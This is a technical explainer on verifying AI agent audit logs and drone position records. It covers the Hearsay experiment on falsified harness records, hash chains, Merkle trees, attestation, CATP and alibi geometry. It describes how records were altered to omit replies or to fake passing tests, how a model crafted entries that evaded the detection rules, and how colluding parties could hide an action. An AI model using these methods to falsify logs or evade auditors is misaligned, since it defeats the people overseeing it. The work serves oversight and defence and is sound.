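| Action and exact arguments | Send email, with recipient and attachment hash | Allows comparison with the limits in the grant |
| Grant and issuer | g-5531, from the authorization server | Tells the auditor where to confirm the permission |
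| Policy version | P-7, version 3 | Fixes the rule that applied at the time |
| Times | Approval, sending and delivery | Show whether approval came first and the grant was still valid |
| Outcome | Delivered, refused or failed | Separates actions that took effect from attempts |
| Earlier attempts | A blocked email and its retry | Show whether the agent reworked a refused email until it passed |
| Writer | Agent, server or gateway | Shows who could have omitted or changed the entry |

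Records can easily omit the exact arguments of an action. According to Zhao, the draft standard's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient, and nobody can check the email against P-7 without them. For the survey drone, the records would need to include its position and the likely error in that position, and the grant entry would need to identify the map version.

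Logs can expose private information, so Zhao recommends that a second record keep only what the decision rule needs. A hash lets the auditor check which attachment the system sent without holding a copy of the confidential draft.

### The Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an outsider can trust the records that real agent software produces. It studied the harness, the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the record of the run.

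They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the records. Thirteen kept no record designed for auditing that preserved its own history. The other three kept a log to which the harness could only add entries, and one of those had a checksum that the harness computed. A language model scored the frameworks and had to quote the code behind each verdict. A second company's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. No human checked this finding, and the survey left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

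The researchers then made one harness, aider, write false records while it ran, and protected those records with a hash chain. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a passage in which the model appeared to report that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because the chain protected exactly what the harness had written.

### Can a careful reader find the changes?

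Dai and colleagues tested whether an expert reader could notice that a record had been altered. They took 115 records of coding tasks and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in a copy of each. They tuned the changes until a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Three models and a panel of people then read the originals and the copies separately.

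The researchers also tested a second writer, a separate process outside the harness's control that kept a ledger of every message between harness and model, every program started and every file changed. Simple matching rules then compared this ledger with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the ledger meant that the harness had omitted something, and an entry found only in the record meant that it had invented or rewritten something.

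| Reader or check | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% of 115 | 5% of 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% of 115 | 20% of 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% of 115 | 42% of 115 |
| People, by majority of three | 37% of 115 | 10% of 115 |
| Second writer, held-out records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 before later exemptions |
| Second writer, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
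| Second writer, same rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Of the models that read the records, Claude Sonnet 5 did best. Gemini flagged more of the altered records, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine ones. The models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the runs, but each overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of its evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

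Omissions were especially hard to find. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's records were faithful, it said that 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply were unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of the 13 honest ones. Newer models may well do better on clumsy changes, but by the lemma, no reader can detect an omission from the record alone if that record looks exactly like an honest record of a shorter run.

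The results for the second writer are not equally convincing. The researchers wrote their matching rules without using the runs that produced the held-out records. But some harnesses legitimately add text, and the researchers wrote some of the exemptions for such text after reading these records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. For the next test they fixed every rule before the runs took place, so its result, 64 alterations found and no false alarms in 84 records, is more convincing. However, one of the two missed alterations was serious, because it changed a failed test to a passed one in the last output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of its text.

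The researchers also gave a model the matching rules and asked it to invent entries that would get past them. The rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because they checked only whether the sentence had occurred. After a repair, the rules caught all 50 attempts in a new round but raised a few more false alarms on one record format.

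### Omissions that nobody planned

The second writer also revealed a fault that the researchers hadn't introduced. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with one model, 37 of the 412 tool calls, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

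SWE-agent refused nearly all of the calls missing from these records, so their absence barely weakens a claim about what the agent did. But the records can't show that the agent never tried to open a forbidden file, because they can omit refused attempts. Each record looks complete, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

Of the 365 harness records that the researchers left unaltered, 33 had gaps or errors that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Most of the records were accurate, but an auditor couldn't have known which ones without the ledger.

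The study covers five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes and all run by one operator. The researchers made the alterations themselves, and real ones may differ. The study tested whether records matched events, not whether agents kept within their permissions. The ledger lists files that changed but not files that the harness only read. A forbidden read, such as a document agent opening a file outside the one folder it may read, would therefore show up only if a logged command carried it out or the file's contents went to the model.

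### Does a second writer only move the trust elsewhere?

An auditor who doubts the agent's log must still trust the gateway's log and whoever runs the gateway. Zhao's proofs assume that the independent writer of the second log is accurate. Even so, a second log makes a false account harder to produce. With only one log, the agent or its team could hide an email by leaving out a line, but a second log means they also need the gateway to fail or its administrators to help, and the two logs must still agree afterwards. How much harder this is depends on how independent the second writer is.

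The audited system must not be able to write to the second record. In the early Hearsay runs, both writers shared a database account, and the harness was given its password. The harness could have added false entries to the ledger, although none of the five did. Dai and colleagues gave the two writers separate accounts for the runs with rules fixed in advance.

Every relevant action also has to go through the second writer. The researchers blocked all network routes from the harness except the one through their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

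Two records drawn from the same source share its errors. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an audit log pass only if every observed change matches an approved and executed action, and every such action matches an observed change. This test can expose an action that changed the wrong target. But the software that runs the agent reports both the changes and the approvals, so the test checks only whether that software's reports agree with each other.

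Dai and colleagues constructed a harder case of a shared error. They altered a harness to replace failed test results with passes before either the model or the record received them, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result as the record. The other half of the ledger held the test program's exit code, a number the program returns when it ends. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the replacement took place and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs. It helped because it came from a point that the altered software couldn't reach.

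Different people should control the two records as well. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a system in which a witness signs the state of a log with a separate key. The same administrators held both keys in the prototype, so the paper acknowledges that administrative independence remains an assumption. The email case has a milder form of the same problem. One department exports the grant log and another exports the gateway log, but both work for the company that made the claim. If the gateway's administrators delete the email to the press and the agent's team omits it too, the remaining records are fully consistent with a month in which the agent stayed within its limits. The lemma applies again, so the records cannot support the claim, but an auditor who doesn't suspect the collusion will wrongly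 return "supported".

A record held outside the company makes that kind of collusion harder. A draft proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, argues for independently held records of agents' actions because operators can change their own logs. Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of the calls. They retrieved copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. They concede that without any outside copy, the ledger would be only a consistency check under the operator's control, and the operator could rewrite it.

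Recipients can also hold outside records. Alshammari and Bahsi require a receipt signed by the receiver, rather than a log entry, as proof that a message arrived. The law firm could provide such receipts for the emails it got. But its records wouldn't show an email sent to a newspaper, and an auditor who doesn't know that the newspaper was involved has no reason to ask there. Recipients are therefore better at confirming known actions than at showing that there were no others, which is why a record at a point that every email must pass is valuable.

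The survey drone has no such point. A second satellite receiver on board would help if the first one broke, but a false satellite signal could make both report the wrong position. That signal wouldn't affect a ground radar run by somebody else, although the radar could miss the drone behind a hill.

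## What do hash chains, signatures and trusted hardware prove?

If the document agent's auditor receives the March log in June, anyone with access to the file could have edited it in the meantime. Cryptographic methods can reveal many such edits, but they can't show that the log was true when the software wrote it. That is why the 28 false records in the Hearsay experiment passed their check.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

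To build a hash chain, the logging program takes each record *rᵢ* in turn, uses a cryptographic hash function *H* to compute

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*)

and stores *hᵢ* next to the record. The starting value *h₀* is fixed, for example as a row of zeros. Since every hash depends on the previous one, the last hash depends on all the records.

Suppose the agent's log has five records, and somebody changes the third so that an email to a newspaper looks like an email to the law firm. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. The last column gives the hashes the auditor computes from the altered log.

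| *i* | Record | Stored hash | Auditor's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the case folder | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Email the law firm | 02fa | 02fa |
| 3 | Email the newspaper, now "Email the law firm" | b94d | 5e30 |
| 4 | Read a draft | e617 | 91c8 |
| 5 | Email the law firm | 3da0 | c27b |

The hashes do not match from record 3 onwards, so the auditor knows that somebody changed the log and where the change begins. If the editor also replaces b94d with 5e30, the first mismatch moves to record 4, because the logging program computed e617 from b94d.

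But the editor can also replace the fourth and fifth hashes, because the formula is public and recomputing the chain takes a fraction of a second. The rebuilt chain is as consistent as the original, so an auditor who has only the file can't tell whether it was edited.

Cutting off the last two records is even easier. The first three still match their stored hashes, and nothing in them shows that there were once five. Sahu (2026), who proposes a record format in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, describes this as a limit of any chain without outside support.

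The usual safeguard is a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of records, held by someone the company doesn't control. If the client has recorded "five records, 3da0", the rebuilt chain fails the check because it ends in c27b, and the shortened chain fails because it has only three records. A real hash is typically 32 bytes long, so a checkpoint is small enough to send over even a poor radio link.

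A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when somebody took it. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP*, a system that records permission decisions for coding agents, using a log of 600 entries with outside checkpoints at entries 200 and 400. When Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, the log's own check still passed, but the holder of the later checkpoint could see that entries were missing. When Zhou cut it to 550, neither check detected the missing entries.

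Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild a chain, because anyone who alters the log also needs the signing key. They don't stop the key holder, which is often the company whose conduct is in question. As Sahu concedes in the draft, a key holder can edit the history and re-sign it from any point. The auditor must also get the matching public key by a separate route. If the key arrives in the same file as the log, a valid signature shows only that one party made both.

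A hash also protects only the data that goes into it. In *AIVS*, another proposed format, Stone (2026) includes seven fields in each record's hash, among them the tool's name, the time and the cost. The hash leaves out the action's inputs, its outputs and any error message, so that the logging program can shorten long outputs. An email's recipient is an input, so somebody could change "newspaper" to "law firm" in an AIVS log without invalidating any hash. The draft nevertheless claims that anyone can verify that every action is unmodified. It also claims cryptographic proof of the exact JavaScript that an agent ran, but the hash doesn't cover the JavaScript either.

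### Merkle trees

To confirm that a hash chain contains a particular email, the auditor has to follow the chain from that email to the end, which is slow if the log has a million records. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining the hashes in pairs. The example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* has four records. If their separate hashes are *a₁* to *a₄*, the logging program computes

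*b₁* = *H*(*a₁*, *a₂*)

*b₂* = *H*(*a₃*, *a₄*)

*head* = *H*(*b₁*, *b₂*).

The head depends on every record, so it can serve as a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that one record is in the tree. Suppose the auditor has the head from a trusted source and wants to check record 3. The logging program supplies *a₄* and *b₁*. The auditor hashes record 3 to get *a₃*, combines it with *a₄* to get *b₂*, combines *b₁* with *b₂*, and compares the result with the head.

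The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the client kept the head of the tree above, and the log now has eight records. The old head covers the left half of the new tree, so

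*new head* = *H*(*old head*, hash of records 5 to 8).

The logging program sends the hash of records 5 to 8, and the client checks the equation. If somebody has changed record 2 since the checkpoint, the new tree no longer contains the old head, and the company can't find a value that makes the equation hold.

The proof is slightly longer when the old tree isn't exactly half of the new one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give an example of a log that grows from three events to seven, where the proof needs five hashes. Their "history tree" is a Merkle tree that grows as events arrive. The logging program can work out the head for any earlier size by treating all later events as empty. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that one event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype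 added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures.

These proofs work only if somebody asks for them. A company could keep two versions of its log, one for the client and one for the regulator, and each would pass every check on its own. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever adds an event to send the log's new head to the auditors immediately, and the auditors to compare the heads they receive. At least one auditor must be honest. If the company knows that nobody will check a new entry, it can alter that entry without being caught.

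An inclusion proof can show that the log contains an email to a newspaper, but an auditor has to read every logged email to show that none went to a stranger. In a summary of such data structures, Google expects a few dedicated auditors to run the checks that need the whole dataset.

### Keys that change after every entry

A drone that has lost its link can't send checkpoints, so anyone who captures it before the link returns could rewrite everything logged since the last checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log that protects the entries written before the capture. This method is called forward-secure logging.

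Before the flight, the drone and a trusted computer share a secret key, *A₀*. For each log entry, the drone

1. adds the entry to a hash chain;
2. uses the current key *Aⱼ* to compute a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key;
3. computes the next key, *Aⱼ₊₁* = *H*(*Aⱼ*);
4. erases *Aⱼ*.

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so a thief who takes over the drone after 1,000 entries finds the key for the next entry but can't work out any earlier key. The thief therefore can't alter those entries without detection. The trusted computer still has *A₀*, so it can compute every key and check the whole log.

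The thief can still delete the last 100 entries but can't write replacements, because the drone has erased the keys for them. A complete log also ends with a closing entry, which the thief can't forge to follow entry 900, so the trusted computer will detect that the end is missing. It can't recover what the deleted entries contained, and a missing closing entry doesn't prove that anyone deleted anything, because a drone that lost power in the air would also leave a log without one.

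Schneier and Kelsey say that no method can protect entries written after the capture, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. They add that cryptography can't prevent entries from being deleted, and that the trusted computer can detect a deletion only when the machine is next in contact. If the link were always fast and reliable, the drone wouldn't need their method, because it could send each entry away as soon as it wrote it.

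The design also assumes that the machine is honest until an attacker takes it over. That fits a stolen drone, but not a survey company that wants to hide its own drone's detour. The company has the drone from the start, so it could copy *A₀* before take-off and later rewrite the log however it liked. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy from the first entry, so they need outside auditors.

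### Remote attestation

Trusted hardware can keep a key out of the company's reach. It may be a separate security chip or an enclave, which is a protected area inside a processor. It can also perform remote attestation, in which the protected hardware signs a statement of which code the machine is running. The details differ between products, but the usual steps are:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
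2. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it, and the chip stores the hashes.
3. An outsider sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the stored hashes together with that number, so the company can't reuse an old answer.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

If the hardware lets only the approved logging program use the log's signing key, the company can't use another program to rebuild the chain and sign it. This is an improvement over keeping the key in an ordinary file.

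But the attestation covers only the code, not the data it receives. If false satellite signals made the drone's receiver report the wrong position, the approved autopilot would still record that position and the chip would sign the record. Signing each position fix inside the receiver wouldn't help, because the fix would already be wrong when it was signed.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) notes that an enclave can run genuine code, pass attestation and still carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions. A language model running in one could do so after a prompt injection. The approved program may also keep poor records. Attestation would have confirmed that SWE-agent, the coding harness that failed to save some tool calls, was the genuine program, even though its records were incomplete.

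Finally, Crosby and Wallach point out that such systems depend on protecting the hardware from someone with complete physical access, and the survey company has that access to its own drone.

### CATP and Proof of Execution

Even an intact log may not show which policy applied to an action, or whether somebody made the decision before the action. CATP and Proof of Execution both try to link these facts.

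CATP works with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. When the agent is about to use a tool, its software pauses and sends CATP the proposed action. An adapter converts the action to a common format, and CATP reads the policy and decides whether to allow the action. It then writes the decision to a hash-chained log, along with hashes of the policy and the converted action. CATP returns its permission only after that record is saved to disk. If the write fails, CATP blocks the action. CATP can later issue a signed receipt for any decision. An auditor can check the receipt offline against a copy of the log up to that entry.

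The most useful result is a fault that Zhou found in CATP's verifier. Zhou tested it on 13 cases with valid signatures, most of which contained a contradiction or lacked the right evidence. The verifier wrongly accepted five receipts in which the decision, tool, time, reason or matching rule disagreed with the log entry that the receipt named, because it checked the signature and the log but never compared those fields. After Zhou added the comparisons, it gave the right answer in all 13 cases.

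Another fault arises before CATP computes any hash, so no later check can correct it. The Codex adapter joins the parts of a command with spaces, so different commands can get the same hash. A print command prints "a b" when given the single text "a b" and "ab" when given "a" and "b" separately, but the adapter turned both commands into the same line. Zhou used constructed inputs and didn't show that an attacker could exploit this.

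The adapters also affect what a policy can block. In another test with constructed inputs, a rule against writing to a folder called "secrets" stopped Claude Code but not Codex, whose file edits have no separate field for the path. A receipt for the Codex edit would correctly record that CATP had allowed it.

Proof of Execution, from the company AlphaBitCore, covers a whole task. Its record has three parts:

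- *C*, a contract that states who authorised the task, what the agent may do and for how long;
- *T*, the signed and hash-linked events;
- *R*, the information needed to replay the task, such as software versions, random seeds and the data that tools returned.

A validator accepts the record if it is well formed and meets five conditions. The task must begin with a valid permission under an unrevoked contract. Every action with an effect must have its own permission from the gateway, within the contract's limits. No effect may follow from a refused action. The hashes, signatures and order of events must be intact. The inputs recorded for each event must match those in *R*.

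Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on an attacker's chance of getting the validator to accept a record although the system broke one of its guarantees:

chance ≤ *negligible* + *ε*(unrecorded effect) + *ε*(undeclared input) + *ε*(clock error).

The first term covers forged signatures and hash collisions. The other three are the probabilities that an effect went unrecorded, that the agent used an input nobody declared, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Better cryptography doesn't reduce any of them. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the gateway's or the recorder's key. So most of the risk lies in how the company set up the system, and the formula gives no way to measure it.

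The paper proposes a way to make unrecorded changes less likely. Only one component holds the credentials needed to change anything, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. If only that component has those credentials, every change has a record.

| | CATP | Proof of Execution |
|---|---|---|
| What it binds together | Policy, converted action, decision, place in the log, signer | Contract, gateway decisions, effects, order of events, replay data |
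| What the developers tested | Contradictory receipts; eight scripted runs in the real coding agents | Altered records and writes without permission, 10,000 trials of each type |
| Result | Five receipts wrongly accepted, none after the repair; all four forbidden actions blocked in the scripted runs | All altered records rejected, no false alarms |
| What it assumes | The agent's software consults CATP and obeys it; the computer and signing key are secure | Gateway and recorder keys are secure; every effect and input is recorded; the clock is reliable |
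| Added delay | About 85 ms per tool call | About 2.7 ms per task |

The delays come from different computers and workloads, so they don't show that one design is faster. CATP's tests are more informative because they could fail, and some did. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that their validator rejected the altered records by construction, which shows that the mechanism works but not that it is secure. The unauthorized writes also appeared in the record that the validator read. The validator couldn't reject a write that bypassed the recorder.

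CATP shows what the system decided about an action, but not whether the action took place. Proof of Execution records the action's effects, but its contract, like any enforced policy, may be the wrong one.

### Draft formats for agent records

Auditors could compare these records more easily if companies used the same format. Several people have proposed formats to the IETF as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that last at most six months unless replaced. An individual draft is its author's proposal, not a standard, and the IETF states on each one that it should be cited only as "work in progress". This applies to AIVS, even though its full title ends in "Verification Standard", and to *Agent Audit Trail*, which Sharif (2026) calls "A Standard Logging Format".

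Sharif's format avoids the gap in AIVS by hashing the whole previous record. But it stores only a hash of the details sent to a tool. An auditor can't read an email's recipient from that hash, for example, and needs the original details from another source to check it.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) comes closest to solving the checkpoint problem. An independent custodian with no financial interest in the agent's behaviour keeps the log and issues a receipt for each record, so the company can't later shorten or rebuild the log. However, the company still writes and submits the records. Their sequence numbers can reveal a lost record, but not an email that the company never recorded.

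| Draft | Published in 2026 | Stated expiry | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 29 March | 29 September 2026 | Common fields for each action, with hashed details |
| Emirdag | April | 15 October 2026 | Log held by an independent custodian |
| Sahu | 16 August | 17 February 2027 | Chain over the exact bytes of each record, which auditors can check offline |
| Stone | September | 8 March 2027 | Archive that includes its own checking program |

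Sharif's draft had expired by 7 October 2026, and Emirdag's was due to expire about a week later. An auditor who receives an archive in Stone's format should get the checking program separately, because a dishonest sender could replace the copy in the archive with a program that always reports success.

Sahu lists seven other drafts with overlapping designs, including Sharif's and Emirdag's, so it is too early to tell which format, if any, will be widely used. Emirdag's proposal for AI agents builds on a general architecture in which services register signed statements and issue receipts for them. According to Sahu, the IETF published that architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026, but the RFC doesn't cover Emirdag's proposal.

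## How can position fixes taken at intervals show that a vehicle never left its area?

A signature can show that nobody has changed the survey drone's position fixes, but the drone could still have left its area between two of them. An auditor can rule this out by showing that it didn't have time to leave and return. *AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) calls such evidence a proof of alibi, because a suspect has an alibi if witnesses saw him so far away shortly before and after the crime that he couldn't have got there and back.

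AliDrone is designed to keep drones out of no-fly zones over private property. Before a flight, the operator asks the auditor which zones are nearby. During the flight, protected hardware on the drone reads the satellite receiver and signs position fixes with a key that the operator can't extract. Afterwards, the operator gives the signed fixes to the auditor. The same reasoning applies to the survey drone, whose forbidden zone is everything outside its marked area.

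### Did the drone have time to leave?

Take two consecutive fixes inside the area, at times *t₁* and *t₂*, and let *d₁* and *d₂* be their distances from the nearest point of the boundary. If the drone left the area and came back between them, it flew at least *d₁* metres to reach the boundary and at least *d₂* metres from the boundary to the next fix. At a top speed of *v*, it can't have flown more than *v*(*t₂* − *t₁*) metres in total. It therefore can't have left if

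*d₁* + *d₂* > *v*(*t₂* − *t₁*).

If two fixes both place the survey drone 50 metres inside the boundary, it would have to fly at least 100 metres to leave and return between them. That takes at least five seconds at its top speed of 20 metres per second, so fixes less than five seconds apart show that it stayed inside. If each fix could be wrong by 5 metres, the drone may have been only 45 metres inside both times, and the fixes must be less than 4.5 seconds apart. For fixes 30 seconds apart, *d₁* + *d₂* must be more than 600 metres, before any allowance for error.

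| Gap between fixes | *d₁* + *d₂* must exceed | Distance inside, if equal for both fixes | The same, with 5 m of error per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 4 m | 2 m | 7 m |
| 1 second | 20 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 50 m | 55 m |
| 30 seconds | 600 m | 300 m | 305 m |
| 3 minutes | 3,600 m | 1,800 m | 1,805 m |

With one fix a second, the company can prove that the drone stayed inside its area if every fix is more than 15 metres inside the boundary. A drone that flies 5 metres inside the boundary commits no violation, but these fixes can't prove it. To get that proof, the company can plan a route further from the boundary or record fixes more often. Recording more than about five fixes a second helps little, because most of the required distance is then an allowance for position error.

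Deleting fixes can't help a dishonest operator pass this test. A detour cut out of a flight log leaves a visible gap, unlike an email missing from an agent's log, and a longer gap makes it harder to show that the vehicle stayed in its area. The fixes must run from take-off to landing, though, because the test can't cover the time before the first fix or after the last.

The points that the drone could have reached between two fixes form an ellipse with the fixes as its foci. These are all the points whose distances from the two fixes add up to no more than *v*(*t₂* − *t₁*). If the whole ellipse lies inside the area, the drone stayed inside.

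Adding *d₁* and *d₂* is a quicker and slightly stricter test, because the two distances may be measured to different points on the boundary. Suppose the drone flies parallel to a straight boundary, 50 metres inside it, and two fixes are 75 metres apart. The shortest route from one fix to the boundary and on to the other is √(75² + 100²) = 125 metres. The ellipse therefore stays inside the boundary if the gap between fixes is under 6.25 seconds, while the simpler test requires a gap under five seconds. Both tests are cautious, since they allow for the drone turning around instantly at full speed.

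Othman, Kuijpers and Grimson (2007), in *A case study of the difficulty of quantifier elimination in constraint databases*, trace the idea to the geographer Hägerstrand's work in the 1970s. If an object's top speed is *v*, then at any time *t* between fixes at *t₁* and *t₂*, it must be within *v*(*t* − *t₁*) of the first position and within *v*(*t₂* − *t*) of the second. They used these limits to solve the "alibi query", the question of whether two moving objects, each known only from occasional fixes, could have met. An auditor could ask the same about a drone and a helicopter.

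### Signing only the fixes that matter

Signing takes processor time, so AliDrone reads the position up to five times a second but signs a fix only when the proof needs it. Let *R* be the number of readings per second, *D₁* the distance from the last signed fix to the nearest forbidden zone, and *D₂* the distance from the current position to that zone. By the next reading, the drone will have had another 1/*R* seconds for a detour, and it may also be *v*/*R* metres closer to the zone. AliDrone therefore signs the current fix when

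*D₁* + *D₂* < *v*(*t₂* − *t₁* + 2/*R*),

since the next reading might come too late. If the survey drone hovered 300 metres inside its boundary, it would need a signed fix about every 30 seconds. At 50 metres, it would need one about every five seconds.

The program that decides when to sign runs outside the protected hardware, so a dishonest operator could alter it. But an altered program could only leave out signatures the operator needs.

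Liu and colleagues tested the system by driving a car with a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and a satellite receiver on board, then replaying the recorded positions to the signing program. On one 12-minute drive, the car started about 30 feet outside a no-fly zone around an airport and moved about three miles away from it. Recording one fix a second produced 649 fixes, while AliDrone needed only 14.

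The other drive covered about a mile of residential streets with 94 houses, each at the centre of a no-fly zone with a radius of 20 feet. At the closest point, the car was 21 feet from a zone. Two fixes a second left 39 gaps in the proof, and three a second left nine. AliDrone did as well as five fixes a second, but it still left a gap 25 feet from a zone because the receiver skipped a reading, leaving 0.4 seconds between fixes. At the assumed top speed of 100 mph, a drone covers about 59 feet in that time, enough to reach the zone and return.

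They also measured how much of the computer's processing capacity the signing program used, which could be at most 25% because the program ran on one of four cores.

| Signed fixes | With a 1,024-bit key | With a 2,048-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a second | 2.17% | 10.94% |
| 3 a second | 3.17% | 16.81% |
| 5 a second | 5.59% | Could not keep up |
| As needed, airport drive | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| As needed, residential drive | 1.57% | No result, because signing was too slow |

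The program used 3.27 MB of memory, or 0.3% of the total. At five fixes a second with the shorter key, it added about 0.01 watts to the computer's power consumption, though the researchers calculated this from processor use and did not measure it. The longer, more secure key was too slow for the dense neighbourhood, but newer hardware would probably be fast enough. Liu and colleagues also suggest signing the whole flight at once, but a drone that crashed before signing would leave no proof.

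AliDrone places the burden of proof on the operator. If the fixes don't rule out an entry, the auditor concludes that the drone entered the zone, whereas Zhao's rules would return "undecidable". On the residential drive, one skipped reading would have been enough for the auditor to find against an innocent operator. AliDrone's rule gives operators a strong reason to keep good records, but a finding based on a gap doesn't establish where the drone was.

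### How far inside did it stay?

A drone that stayed 30 metres inside its limits and one that stayed half a metre inside both count as compliant, although a small position error could mean that the second drone actually left its area. Engineers measure the difference with signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "the drone is always inside its area". They can use it to judge whether each statement is true or false and also to calculate a number for it, called its robustness.

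*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) uses the most common rules for calculating robustness. For "always", the robustness is the smallest value at any reading, and for "and", it is the smaller of the two values. A positive result means the system kept to the limit, a negative result means it broke the limit, and zero is inconclusive.

Suppose the survey drone must always be inside its area and below a height limit.

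| Time | Distance inside the boundary | Distance below the height limit | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 42 m | 38 m | 38 m |
| 2 s | 28 m | 36 m | 28 m |
| 3 s | 33 m | 37 m | 33 m |

The smallest number in the last column is 28, so the robustness is 28 metres. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, prove that any path that stays within that distance of the recorded one also satisfies the rule. An error of up to 5 metres in each fix therefore can't change the verdict, and the robustness would still be between 23 and 33 metres. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves more generally that a bounded measurement error changes the robustness by a bounded amount.

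Adding the 40-minute time limit would be awkward, because finding the smaller of 28 metres and 60 seconds requires someone to decide how many metres to treat as equivalent to one second.

The 28 metres also apply only to the moments when the drone took a fix. Fainekos and Pappas work out when readings taken at intervals can settle a claim about the whole period. Essentially, the system must not be able to change by more than its robustness between readings. For the drone, the smallest possible margin between two fixes is

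(*d₁* + *d₂* − *v*(*t₂* − *t₁*)) / 2,

which is positive exactly when the alibi condition holds. The worst case in the table is the last second, when the margin could have fallen to (28 + 33 − 20) / 2 = 20.5 metres. Allowing 5 metres of error per fix, the drone stayed at least 15.5 metres within both limits throughout.

An auditor who receives every fix also learns the drone's whole route, which the company's customers may want to keep private. Liu and colleagues suggest encrypting each fix with its own key, so that the operator can reveal only the two fixes around a disputed moment. Koll and colleagues describe a method for two parties to calculate the robustness together while one keeps the recorded path secret and the other keeps the rule secret. *ZAPS* (2025), a protocol for authenticating drones, uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a flight path complied without revealing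 it. With all of these methods, the auditor still needs evidence that the hidden positions were true.

### When the inputs are wrong

The alibi condition is simple geometry, so a false proof must come from a wrong speed, time, position or boundary.

Liu and colleagues took their top speed of 100 mph from an FAA rule. The typical drones they describe flew at up to 40 mph, but a faster drone could break the legal limit, and an operator willing to enter a no-fly zone may also be willing to speed. The auditor therefore needs a limit based on the fastest the drone can physically travel over the ground. If the survey drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air with a tailwind of 10, it covers 30 metres of ground each second, so two fixes 50 metres inside the boundary show that it stayed inside only if they were taken no more than 3.3 seconds apart.

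A slow clock has a similar effect. If it records a six-second gap as 4.9 seconds, the two fixes pass the test, although the drone had time to fly 120 metres. A constant clock error doesn't affect the test, because only the difference between the times matters, but it could affect whether the flight appears to fall within the permitted hours.

Position errors can be random or systematic. If a receiver always places the drone 8 metres farther from the boundary than it is, comparing the fixes with each other won't reveal this bias, and an allowance of 5 metres won't cover it. The company could check for a bias before take-off by placing the drone on a point with a known position.

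Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, can produce much larger errors. According to the European Commission (2025), a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. The problem is particularly common around the Baltic and Black Seas and in parts of the Middle East. An honest company's log could therefore be false, and could even show a drone outside its area when it was inside. Where spoofing is common, one fix outside the boundary is thus weaker evidence of a violation. A sudden jump of 300 kilometres is easy to detect afterwards because no drone could have travelled that far so quickly, but a slow drift is harder to detect.

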